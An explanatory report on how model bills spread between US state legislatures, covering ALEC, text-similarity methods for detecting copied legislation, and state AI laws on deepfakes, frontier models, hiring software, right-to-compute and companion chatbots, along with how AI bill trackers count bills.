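ALEC's model bills cover most areas of state policy and now include some on AI. ALEC's closest counterpart on the left is the State Innovation Exchange, which grew out of ALICE, an online library of progressive bills that University of Wisconsin professor Joel Rogers founded in 2012. ALICE had much less money than ALEC and no legislators as members. Hertel-Fernandez told reporters in 2019 that progressives had failed to match ALEC mainly because they had not invested in relationships. ALEC approaches legislators when they are first elected and sees them at events every year.

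The Uniform Law Commission is a nonpartisan, state-appointed body that drafts uniform laws, mostly on subjects where differences between states get in the way of business, such as sales contracts. It publishes its texts under its own name, so their source is clear. Federal agencies also write model state acts, sometimes together with the Commission, as Zimmerman describes in the *Yale Law Journal*. The Council of State Governments, also nonpartisan, publishes suggested legislation drawn largely from laws states have already passed.

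### Which legislators use ALEC's bills

Hertel-Fernandez asked why some legislators use ALEC's bills and others don't. He argued that ALEC gives legislators private policy capacity, meaning help with research and drafting that many of them lack. When a business group supplies that help, business-friendly laws become easier to pass than other laws. His argument implies that legislators with few resources will use ALEC's help most, especially if they already sympathise with business.

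He tested this with a leaked ALEC document listing the model bills that each state had enacted in 1995, which came to 231 laws in 49 states. (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.) Virginia enacted 21, while the median state enacted three. He combined the list with a survey of state legislators from the same year and measured their resources in several ways:

- the time they spent on campaigning, constituents and district projects, relative to the time they spent on legislation
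- spending on the legislature per member, leaving out salaries
- an index of legislative professionalism, which combines salaries, spending on staff and other resources, and the length of the session

His model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the largest share. A one standard deviation rise in professionalism goes with nearly two fewer laws. The effects of ideology and business ties were smaller, at about one law each.

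State averages can mislead about individuals, so he also calculated the share of sponsored bills that matched an ALEC model for each of 1,236 legislators in ten states. The average was 15 percent, but the median was 3 percent. He used the number of committee leadership posts to measure resources, because committee leaders usually have more staff and expertise. Legislators with no such posts drew about 17 percent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more. Ideology mattered more than party, and about 36 percent of the legislators who weren't Republicans had sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

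Hertel-Fernandez also argues that scarce resources matter most among conservatives. His model predicts a gap of eleven ALEC laws between the least and most professional legislatures in the most conservative state, and a gap of three in the most liberal state. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model multiplies effects together, so states that enact many ALEC bills would show a larger gap anyway. The term that tests for any additional difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, either for states or for individual legislators.

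The main finding has limits too, most of which he acknowledges. It rests on one year, although the states that enacted many ALEC bills in 1995 tended to do so in 2009 as well (a correlation of 0.43). ALEC compiled the list, but he checked it against the laws of ten states and nearly all the entries matched. The data can't show that a legislature with more staff would have passed fewer ALEC bills, so for that he relies on what people involved said. Gene Whisnant, a Republican legislator in Oregon, called ALEC a great resource for someone whose staff consisted of his wife, working half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session. Environmental groups that oppose ALEC explained its success in much the same way.

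Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills, according to LSE (2015), a post on the London School of Economics' blog about American politics. This seems to conflict with Hertel-Fernandez's result, but the two may be compatible because Hertel-Fernandez measured the share of a legislator's bills that came from ALEC. A senior legislator who introduces 80 bills is more likely than a newcomer who introduces five to include at least one from ALEC, and can still depend on ALEC for a smaller share of their bills.

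### How software detects copying

Hertel-Fernandez could rely on ALEC's list of its successes. No such list exists for most model bills, so researchers use computers to compare their text with that of state bills. To illustrate the main methods, suppose a model bill reads "Developers of covered models shall publish a safety plan before release" and a state bill reads "Developers of large models shall publish a written safety plan before release".

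Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in the two texts and ignores the order of the words:

cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are the lists of word counts for the two texts. The top of the fraction is each word's count in one text times its count in the other, added up over all words. The bottom is the square root of the sum of one text's squared counts, times the same figure for the other text. The score runs from 0 for texts with no word in common to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. No word repeats within either clause, so the top is the number of words they share, which is ten. The clauses have 11 and 12 words, so the bottom is √11 × √12, or about 11.5. The score is 0.87.

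Local sequence alignment takes account of word order. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman devised the standard method in 1981 to compare genetic sequences. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied it to about 500,000 state bills. The program looks for the two passages that give the highest total when each matching word earns 3 points, each mismatched word costs 2 and each gap costs 3. (In their version, further words in the same gap cost less.)

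In the example, "Developers of" scores 6 points. The mismatch between "covered" and "large" lowers the total to 4, and "models shall publish a" raises it to 16. The added word "written" leaves a gap in the model bill's text, which lowers the total to 13, and the last four words raise it to 25. The program resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, so it can find one copied paragraph inside a long bill that is otherwise original. Cosine similarity for the whole bill would mostly reflect the original part.

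Both methods can go wrong. The table adds three more invented comparisons.

| Texts compared | Alignment score | Cosine similarity | True relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model clause and the edited clause above | 25 | 0.87 | Copied with small changes |
| The model clause and "No company may launch a powerful AI system until it has described its safeguards publicly" | 3 | 0.08 | Much the same policy in new words |
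| "This act shall take effect on the first day of January following its passage", in an AI bill and in a bill on fishing licences | 42 | 1.00 | Unrelated bills |
| "The state may sue the developer" and "The developer may sue the state" | 10 | 1.00 | Opposite policies |

The paraphrase shares only the word "a" with the model, so neither method would detect it. The clause that sets the law's effective date scores higher than the copied clause because legislatures use the same procedural language, or boilerplate, in every kind of bill. Scores for whole bills are less likely to mislead than scores for single sentences, but a long bill can contain a lot of boilerplate.

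Linder and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the scores of passages that use common language. They compare each matching passage with 1,000 other randomly chosen matches and multiply its score by one minus the average similarity. If the effective-date sentence had an average similarity of 0.7 to other matches and the safety-plan clause 0.1, their scores would become 12.6 and 22.5, and the copied clause would rank higher.

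This correction doesn't remove every innocent match. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns that seat-belt laws are nearly identical in many states and that most opioid bills contain a standard definition of opioids. Those passages are rare enough in state law as a whole to keep a high score, even though they don't show that a lobby wrote the bill.

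Researchers also have to choose a minimum score for a match to count. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which reporters have used to find model bills, gives 2 points for each matching word. Its makers found decent matches only above 100, a score that takes at least 50 matching words to reach. A lower cut-off would catch shorter copies but also more boilerplate.

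Linder and colleagues tested alignment against tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by subject. Two bills with an alignment score above 100 were usually in the same table, but most pairs from the same table scored lower. On a measure that combines false matches and missed ones, alignment did only slightly better than cosine similarity (0.17 against 0.15, with 0.06 for guessing). The test is a little unfair to both methods, since two bills on the same subject can propose quite different things, but text searches clearly miss many related bills.

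High similarity doesn't guarantee the same policy either. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, calculated a cosine similarity of 88 out of 100 between Florida's "stand your ground" law and Oklahoma's later version. Florida's law lets people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. One of the few differences was that Oklahoma extended this protection to people at work.

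### Less professional legislatures copy more

Hansen and colleagues used cosine similarity to test the link between resources and copying in laws from any source. They compared each of nearly 400 bills that states passed on 12 policies between 1982 and 2014 with the most similar law that another state had passed earlier. They also modelled which states adopted each policy, since only those states had a text to compare.

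Less professional legislatures copied more. The statistical model predicts that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower on the 100-point scale than a law in New Hampshire, which has the least. With another index of professionalism, the difference is 14 points. Staff spending seemed to matter more than salaries or session length, but this result was not statistically significant in a model with looser assumptions, so the researchers treat it as tentative.

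A model bill on the subject raised similarity by about nine points. More professional legislatures also tended to copy less on the six policies for which the researchers found no model bill, so legislatures short of staff copy other states as well as interest groups.

A later study, Hansen and Jansa's *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (2021), limits this finding. It looked at 18 policies and found that low-resource legislatures copied more than high-resource ones on simpler subjects but reworked complex policies about as much. Complex laws may need more changes to fit a state's existing code, which forces even a small staff to rework them.

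### How many bills come from models

USA Today and The Arizona Republic published the best-known count of bills copied from model legislation in 2019. They found that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 such bills over eight years, and that more than 2,100 had become law. Reporters compiled more than 2,100 model bills and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills in the states and Congress.

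According to the Center for Public Integrity's page on the method, the program first looked for a shared keyword and a shared string of six words. It then gave each pair of texts up to 100 points, based on the longest shared string and on how many strings of at least five and at least ten words the texts had in common. The newspapers counted only pairs that scored 80 or more. The main article describes those bills as almost entirely copied, while the method page uses the more cautious phrase "substantial portions". The points can't be converted into a percentage of copied text.

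The true number of bills based on models is probably higher than 10,000. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were likely copies, many groups keep their models private, and the program couldn't catch paraphrases. But 10,000 is only about 1 percent of the bills searched. The 21 percent that became law is also weak evidence of the power of model bills without the rate for ordinary bills in the same legislatures.

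The largest source of the 10,000 bills was the nonpartisan Council of State Governments, not a special interest, with more than 4,300 bills introduced and 950 enacted. ALEC came next, with nearly 2,900 introduced and more than 600 enacted. A bill that matches one of the Council's texts may well have been copied from the state law that the Council used as its source. Some of ALEC's models also began as state laws. Florida passed its stand your ground law in 2005, with two ALEC members as sponsors, and ALEC turned it into a model months later.

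The newspapers searched for copies of model bills, a method that can't show where most legislation comes from. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Kroeger, Karch and Callaghan 2022) started from the legislation instead, comparing more than 2,400 state bills that challenged 12 national policies with one another and with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write their own text or borrow from another state than to use a model. The paper concludes that special interests sometimes exploit state legislatures but that this is far from the norm.

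This fits the newspapers' figures better than their headlines, since even 20,000 copies would be about 2 percent of the bills they searched. Kroeger and colleagues studied only bills against national policies, though, and organised groups have good reason to supply text for those, so the share of model bills might be lower elsewhere. It could also be higher on technical subjects that matter to one industry and that few legislators follow.

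Copying another state is also hard to distinguish from copying a model bill. If Texas copies a model bill and Oklahoma then copies Texas, Oklahoma's closest match may be the Texas law, although the words came from an interest group. Hansen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kristin Garrett and Jansa found model text spreading this way. So a finding that states mostly copy each other could understate how far model bills spread.

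Whether states borrow more from interest groups or from other states depends on the issue. LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, traced the text of state bans on gender-affirming care and on conversion therapy. States borrowed heavily from both sources for both kinds of ban, but interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care.

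### Hidden interests or tested law

Defenders of model bills argue that states should learn from one another and that a legislator with no staff can't write every bill from scratch. "This is how all laws are written," a lawyer at the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, told reporters. States seem to prefer text from laws that courts have upheld. According to LSE (2016), about 3 percent of the text of a new law normally comes from an earlier state's law. The share rises to 7 percent if the Supreme Court has upheld the earlier law, and to 21 percent if the federal appeals court that covers the borrowing state has upheld it.

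That research is about laws that states had already passed and courts had reviewed, but a model bill can spread before anyone knows whether the policy works. ALEC adopted Florida's stand your ground law as a model within months, before anyone could have learned much about it. Legislators may not be looking for that kind of evidence anyway. Karch (2024), in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*, points out that they also copy policies they think will help them win re-election.

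Some groups may even want an untested law. Yingling and Mallinson argue in *Courts-First Federalism* (2024) that states use model legislation to bring cases that could limit federal power. The Supreme Court agreed to review 17 percent of the ALEC-model laws in their sample, compared with 1 percent of other cases. The Court may find such laws more important, but the high rate of review doesn't suggest that legislatures adopted model bills for legal certainty.

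Copying can also spread mistakes. In 2014 Missouri's governor, Jay Nixon, vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports research by Robert Dorrell and Joshua Jansa suggesting that states that copied a policy got better results than states without it, but worse results than states that adapted it. A legislature without the staff to adapt a bill may realistically have to choose between copying one and having no law.

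That defence works best when people agree on what a law is for. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so a state can copy a seat-belt law and check whether it helped. The asbestos bill moved costs between patients and companies, so whether it succeeded depends on whose costs one wants to reduce. In such cases, legislators need to know who wrote the bill, and its name may not help them. The Goldwater Institute and a chain of cancer hospitals paid for focus groups to test the name "Right to Try" for a bill on experimental drugs. It passed in 41 states and then in Congress, although the Food and Drug Administration was already approving more than 90 percent of requests to use unapproved drugs.

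Critics of model bills want groups and legislators to disclose where a bill's text came from. Text searches can identify some sources without a new law, but once reporters search for copied text, a group can reword its models for each state, which will reduce the number of matches even if the group's influence doesn't fall. A disclosure rule could also cover reworded bills, but it would depend on sponsors knowing the source. Of the more than 50 sponsors of model bills whom reporters interviewed in 2019, 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill themselves.

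## Model bills in AI legislation

Some AI bills spread the way ALEC's model bills do, from an outside group's draft to legislators in many states. Others begin as one state's law, which advocates and companies then promote elsewhere. Readers often can't tell from the finished text which happened, because the same groups may help write the first state's law, and groups also base their model bills on existing statutes. Bills on election deepfakes, frontier models, automated decisions and chatbots have each spread differently.

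### Election deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered, usually with AI, so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Public Citizen, a liberal consumer advocacy group, campaigns against deepfakes in elections with a model bill and a bill tracker.

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* bars anyone from knowingly distributing a deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party within 90 days of an election unless it carries a notice that AI made or altered it. The candidate can ask a court to stop publication. The maximum fine is $1,000 for most violations and $10,000 for repeat offenders. Satire is exempt.

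Public Citizen (2023) announced the tracker on 20 November 2023. By the end of that month, five states had passed election deepfake laws: Texas and California in 2019, Minnesota and Washington in May 2023, and Michigan in November 2023. The model bill can't have been the source of the two 2019 laws, and its wording suggests that Public Citizen borrowed from the states. Its exemptions for websites and satire refer to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", which the bill never defines. California's 2019 law used and defined that term, so the drafters probably copied the exemptions and missed a few places where they needed to change the wording.

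According to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated in October 2026, 28 more states have since enacted a law: 16 in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in 2026. Massachusetts' law has expired, and a court struck down Hawaii's. These laws came after the tracker and possibly after the model bill, but 2024 was also a presidential election year. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), a guide from ALEC, lists the robocall among the episodes that alarmed regulators. New Hampshire enacted two deepfake laws in the summer of 2024.

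Public Citizen's drafts do reach legislators. Slides in the Alaska Legislature's files link to the group's separate model law on sexual deepfakes. But announcements such as Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* give the number of laws, with no claim that the group wrote them, so the rising total doesn't measure the campaign's success. The record supports a smaller claim, that Public Citizen supplied a convenient draft on a subject that both parties already wanted to address.

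States changed the model bill's penalties. The model has only fines, but Kuckuk (2025) testified to Vermont legislators that Texas allows up to a year in prison and Mississippi up to five years for deepfakes intended to incite violence. The testimony also covered a 2024 ruling in which a federal court found that California had a compelling reason to protect its elections but had not drawn its law narrowly enough. Public Citizen's tracker lists California's 2024 laws as enacted and does not mention the ruling. Vermont enacted its own law in March 2026.

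### Frontier models: California, New York and Illinois

Frontier AI bills place duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. The group's June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. In an analysis, a California Assembly committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047.

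Outside groups helped write SB 53, and the legislature disclosed their role. A floor analysis, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source", California's term for the group that proposed a bill. The first works mainly on economic policy, and the other two are AI safety groups. This is roughly the disclosure that critics of ALEC ask for, although it doesn't show who wrote which passage.

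California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

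New York's legislature had already passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, with different wording from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it late that year on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, describes the amended version as closely aligned with SB 53.

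Illinois started from California's text. One early bill, Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, repeated a sentence from California's legislative findings, which explain why a legislature acted and impose no duties. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that SB 315, the bill that became law, passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five Republicans opposed. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group that also worked on California's text, helped shape SB 315. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure laws, promoted the bill in the Illinois Senate Democrats' press release *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

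The table compares California's law with the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate sent to the House.

| Provision | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same |
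| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state's emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |

The definition of catastrophic risk is the clearest case of copying. All 61 words of its opening sentence in Illinois's law, including "one billion dollars", appear in the same order in California's. That sentence alone would score at least 174 points under the alignment scoring Linder and colleagues used, where a score of 100 for two whole bills usually means they are related. The two laws' definitions of a critical safety incident also match. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds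 in New York's amended act too.

Illinois changed the duties more than the definitions. It shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, the same as New York's, and added independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits every year. Accounts of New York's law differ. Dougherty reported that it requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as the only US jurisdiction with any such audit requirement. Amendments to New York's law may explain the disagreement, since NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) mentions that the state initially passed a similar requirement.

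TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards to guide them. Wisor had the opposite concern, that the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) found that a handful of other states introduced similar bills in 2026 and that Connecticut enacted only the whistleblower protections.

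### OpenAI and a standard set by three states

OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind, but both it and Anthropic supported Illinois's. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. Engine reports that OpenAI described this as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

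The mechanism is plausible because a developer can't easily sell one model in Chicago and a different one in Houston, and writing one safety framework is cheaper than writing several. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects developers to meet the strictest common standard everywhere, as many companies did with the European Union's privacy rules. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 40 percent of the American AI market and 20 percent of the population.

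OpenAI may also have endorsed the shared text because it expected regulation and could live with this version. The text mostly requires disclosures that leading developers were already making voluntarily, and according to California's own findings, the major developers had adopted safety frameworks before the law. Whatever OpenAI's motives, most Americans would live under rules that their own legislators never voted on, at least until Congress acts. The Obernolte–Trahan draft in the House would turn much of the states' template into federal law.

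### Workplace decisions and Workday's model

Workday sells software for hiring and managing staff, including AI tools that screen applicants. According to The Record's early 2024 investigation, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, the company marked its model bill confidential but shared it widely with state legislators. Bills with closely matching language appeared in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington within six weeks.

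Critics objected most to a clause that limited the rules to software that is the "controlling factor" in a decision. If software scored 500 applicants and a manager picked one after reading only the 20 highest-scoring applications, the employer could argue that the manager controlled the decision and the rules didn't apply, although the software had eliminated 480 people. The model bill also relied on companies' own impact assessments instead of independent audits and gave workers no right to sue. Workday defended the clause as a way to separate automated decisions from those in which an informed person stays in control.

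Legislators were open about Workday's help. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind that state's bill, said he considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release on the California bill quoted a Workday executive who was pleased to have contributed to it. Workday denied lobbying on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, and the model's wording could have reached those states through another state's bill. Maroney ran a working group for legislators from many states, and a Workday executive addressed it that March.

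These bills spread quickly as proposals but had little success as law. Connecticut's bill passed the state Senate but failed in May 2024. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* recounts that Colorado enacted a law that month with a broader test, which covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The legislature replaced that law in 2026, before it took effect, with one based mainly on notice and disclosure. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

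Workday's opponents have also written model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published the Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from the Communications Workers of America union, lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to look out for.

### ALEC and the right to compute

ALEC's task force on communications and technology developed the seven model AI policies in its 2026 toolkit. Morabito presents them as an alternative to licensing, mandatory audits and rules for "high-risk" uses. In July 2025, ALEC's members adopted a model ban on taxes that single out AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, reports in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that it drafted the ban.

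The most ambitious proposal, the Right to Compute Act, would let government restrict the lawful private use of computers and software only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and many laws fail it.

Montana enacted its *Right to Compute Act* in April 2025, after work by the Frontier Institute, a local think tank. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* web page credits that law as the inspiration for its model right-to-compute bill. The advocacy group ALEC Action says in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that New Hampshire's bill builds on ALEC's model. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault, who support these laws, list similar bills in Ohio and South Carolina, each backed by a local think tank.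 Montana's is the only enacted law on their list.

New Hampshire legislators first tried to put the right to compute into the state constitution, but the House rejected the amendment. An ordinary law, unlike a constitutional amendment, can't stop a later legislature from passing a frontier AI bill that conflicts with it. Montana's law also isn't entirely deregulatory. It requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, as do the bills in Ohio and South Carolina.

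### What text comparisons have found

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) searched 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 for text copied from three model bills. It counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in the bill. The matching program allowed small edits and ignored sentences of fewer than ten words.

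| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday's model | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 25 matches amount to at most 1.4 percent of the bills, close to the share that newspapers found in all areas of state law. Workday matches fell after critical news coverage, which Pham and colleagues suggest may have contributed. The study comes from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the ACLU isn't neutral on these model bills. One of its lawyers criticised Workday's model bill in The Record, and it endorsed a federal bill that matches the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence, apart from a missing section on data security.

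The method also misses short but important copied passages. Connecticut's bill fell below the cut-off, although Maroney had received Workday's model and The Record found that key language in the bill matched it nearly word for word. A copied clause about controlling factors can decide whom a law covers, but it counts as only one of the ten sentences required.

The matches don't show who copied whom either. ALEC finalised its model AI act in August 2024. It proposes an office of AI policy and a "learning laboratory" to study regulation, both of which Utah had created that March, so the one match from Utah probably reflects ALEC copying Utah. Pham and colleagues didn't include Public Citizen's model, so how much of it ended up in the deepfake laws remains unmeasured.

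Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Similar text mostly came from legislators reintroducing their own state's bills or filing near-duplicates in the same session, and states reused little of one another's text. A 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the text shared between states was mostly definitions. The paper probably uses the same bills, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

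Both fit the Illinois case, where the state kept California's definitions almost unchanged and altered the duties. But their data end in 2025, before Illinois adopted California's text. Copying may also be more common in documents that no legislature votes on. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found passages from a template by TeachAI, an education initiative, in the guidance that West Virginia and Utah issued to schools.

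### Chatbots

Companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, were the most active area of state AI lawmaking in 2026. Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states and found that at least a dozen of the bills became law. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 enacted laws by 1 July, with six of the laws in states under full Democratic control and eight in states under full Republican control.

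Neither account names an outside group as the author of these bills. The closest thing to a model is a pair of laws that California and New York enacted in 2025, and Brennen finds that most of the new laws build on them. The laws share duties to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. Washington's law, for example, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express suicidal thoughts.

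States added very different provisions to this core:

- Oregon lets individuals sue.
- Georgia covers chatbots embedded in other products, with no exemption.
- Maine, which in 2025 had required only disclosure, banned therapy chatbots.
- Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, according to Engine, and allowed damages of $150,000. In the same session it enacted another law that only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation.

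Republican-sponsored bills were also more likely to include strong age checks and parental controls. These differences suggest that legislators borrowed the idea of a chatbot law more than its text. These accounts don't compare the bills' wording, though, and two laws can impose the same duty in different words.

Outside groups shaped the debate on AI and children. The advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the LEAD for Kids Act, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. The bill's backers then turned it into a ballot initiative, a route that bypasses the legislature.

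### Copying rules before anyone has tested them

AI laws are especially likely to spread untested, as states often copy them before they have been in force for a year, and sometimes before they take effect. Colorado's governor warned about his state's 2024 law on the day he signed it, and the legislature spent two years trying to scale it back. Meanwhile, according to R Street, a free-market think tank, legislators in other states, including Texas and South Carolina, proposed laws that followed the same pattern. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so no one learned how the original would have worked in practice. R Street gives a similar account of a California rule on labelling AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for changes before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

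An R Street article opposes most of these laws on their merits and recommends ALEC's model bills, which are no better tested. ALEC turned Montana's right-to-compute law into a model bill less than a year after Montana enacted it.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but three states' frontier AI laws still use the figure. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less of it, those models will fall outside all three laws.

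The shared definition of a critical safety incident also has a possible gap. Stealing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, counts as an incident under the relevant clause only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft until someone is harmed. Legislators may have intended this to keep reports few and serious, or it may be a mistake that Illinois copied.

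Regular review would reduce the danger. California's law has a state department recommend updates to the definitions every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier bill, would have given a state agency a similar task, but it stalled in May 2026. The version of SB 315 that went to the House calls for an annual report starting in 2029, with recommended updates "if any". Even a good review in California wouldn't change the law in Illinois or New York, where legislators would have to pass each correction themselves.

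The main argument for copying is that uniform text lowers the cost of compliance. Engine complains that a start-up with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Clyde Shavers, the Washington legislator who worked with Workday on his bill, used the same argument to support cooperation between legislatures. Companies need lawyers to interpret every new definition, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

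This argument is stronger for definitions than for duties. If two states disagree about which models count as frontier models, a developer has to analyse each law separately. If they differ only on reporting deadlines, the developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one, such as 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 largely keeps California's definitions but tightens the duties. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognised as equivalent, which saves work without requiring identical text.

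The case for uniform state laws doesn't settle which text states should adopt. Workday's lobbyists also asked legislators to harmonise their bills, and if every state had adopted the company's "controlling factor" clause, compliance would have cost little, partly because many employers would have had no obligations. On frontier models, Engine warns that a common template may suit the largest developers but should worry the start-ups that build on their models. These start-ups fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so any burden would have to reach them indirectly, for instance through the terms on which large developers offer access.

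## AI bill trackers and the use of their counts

Engine, which complains that a start-up can face a dozen sets of obligations, reports that legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. People who want Congress to override state AI laws often cite figures like this. The figures come from bill trackers and depend on what each tracker's makers choose to include. For 2025, one organisation counted 1,208 state AI bills and another counted 210.

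### How a tracker is made

Most trackers start with a keyword search of newly filed bills. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" would miss many AI bills because legislators use other words. In *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) report, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found chatbot bills that used the terms "AI companion", "mental health chatbot" and "bot". Other bills regulated "deepfakes" or "synthetic content" without defining generative AI. Adding words such as "algorithm" and "automated" catches more of these bills, but also more that have little to do with AI. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a report on Colorado that draws on a state AI tracker, mentions early bills on solar energy systems and workforce platforms that touched on related technology.

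Someone then has to read the results and decide which bills to count. The main choice is whether a bill must be mostly about AI or need only mention it. CAID counts 108 AI-related bills in Colorado since 2021. AI was the primary subject of 38, and 13 of those became law. A company lobbyist could truthfully cite the 108, while a supporter of regulation could cite the 13.

Legislators often file the same text in both chambers, and trackers also differ in how they count a proposal with more than one bill number. Steptoe (2026), a law firm's tracker, lists a California chatbot proposal once, under both its Assembly and Senate numbers, while a tracker that counts bill numbers would count it twice.

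Old bills cause a similar problem, because 23 states let bills carry over from 2025 into 2026. JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) reported 300 AI bills by 1 February 2026, of which about 130 were carried over and 240 were either newly filed or had moved that year. Since only about 170 of the 300 were new, about 70 of the 240 were older bills that had advanced. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, wrote that by some estimates legislators had introduced at least 240 bills by the same date, in addition to many held over. They don't name the estimate. If it was JD Supra's, their figure counts about 70 older bills as new.

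The think tank American Action Forum sorts federal bills by their intent in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The "Mitigating Harms" category includes both a bill that would make chatbot companies get parental consent for teenage users and a bill that would only have the Commerce Department study AI and the security of telecommunications networks.

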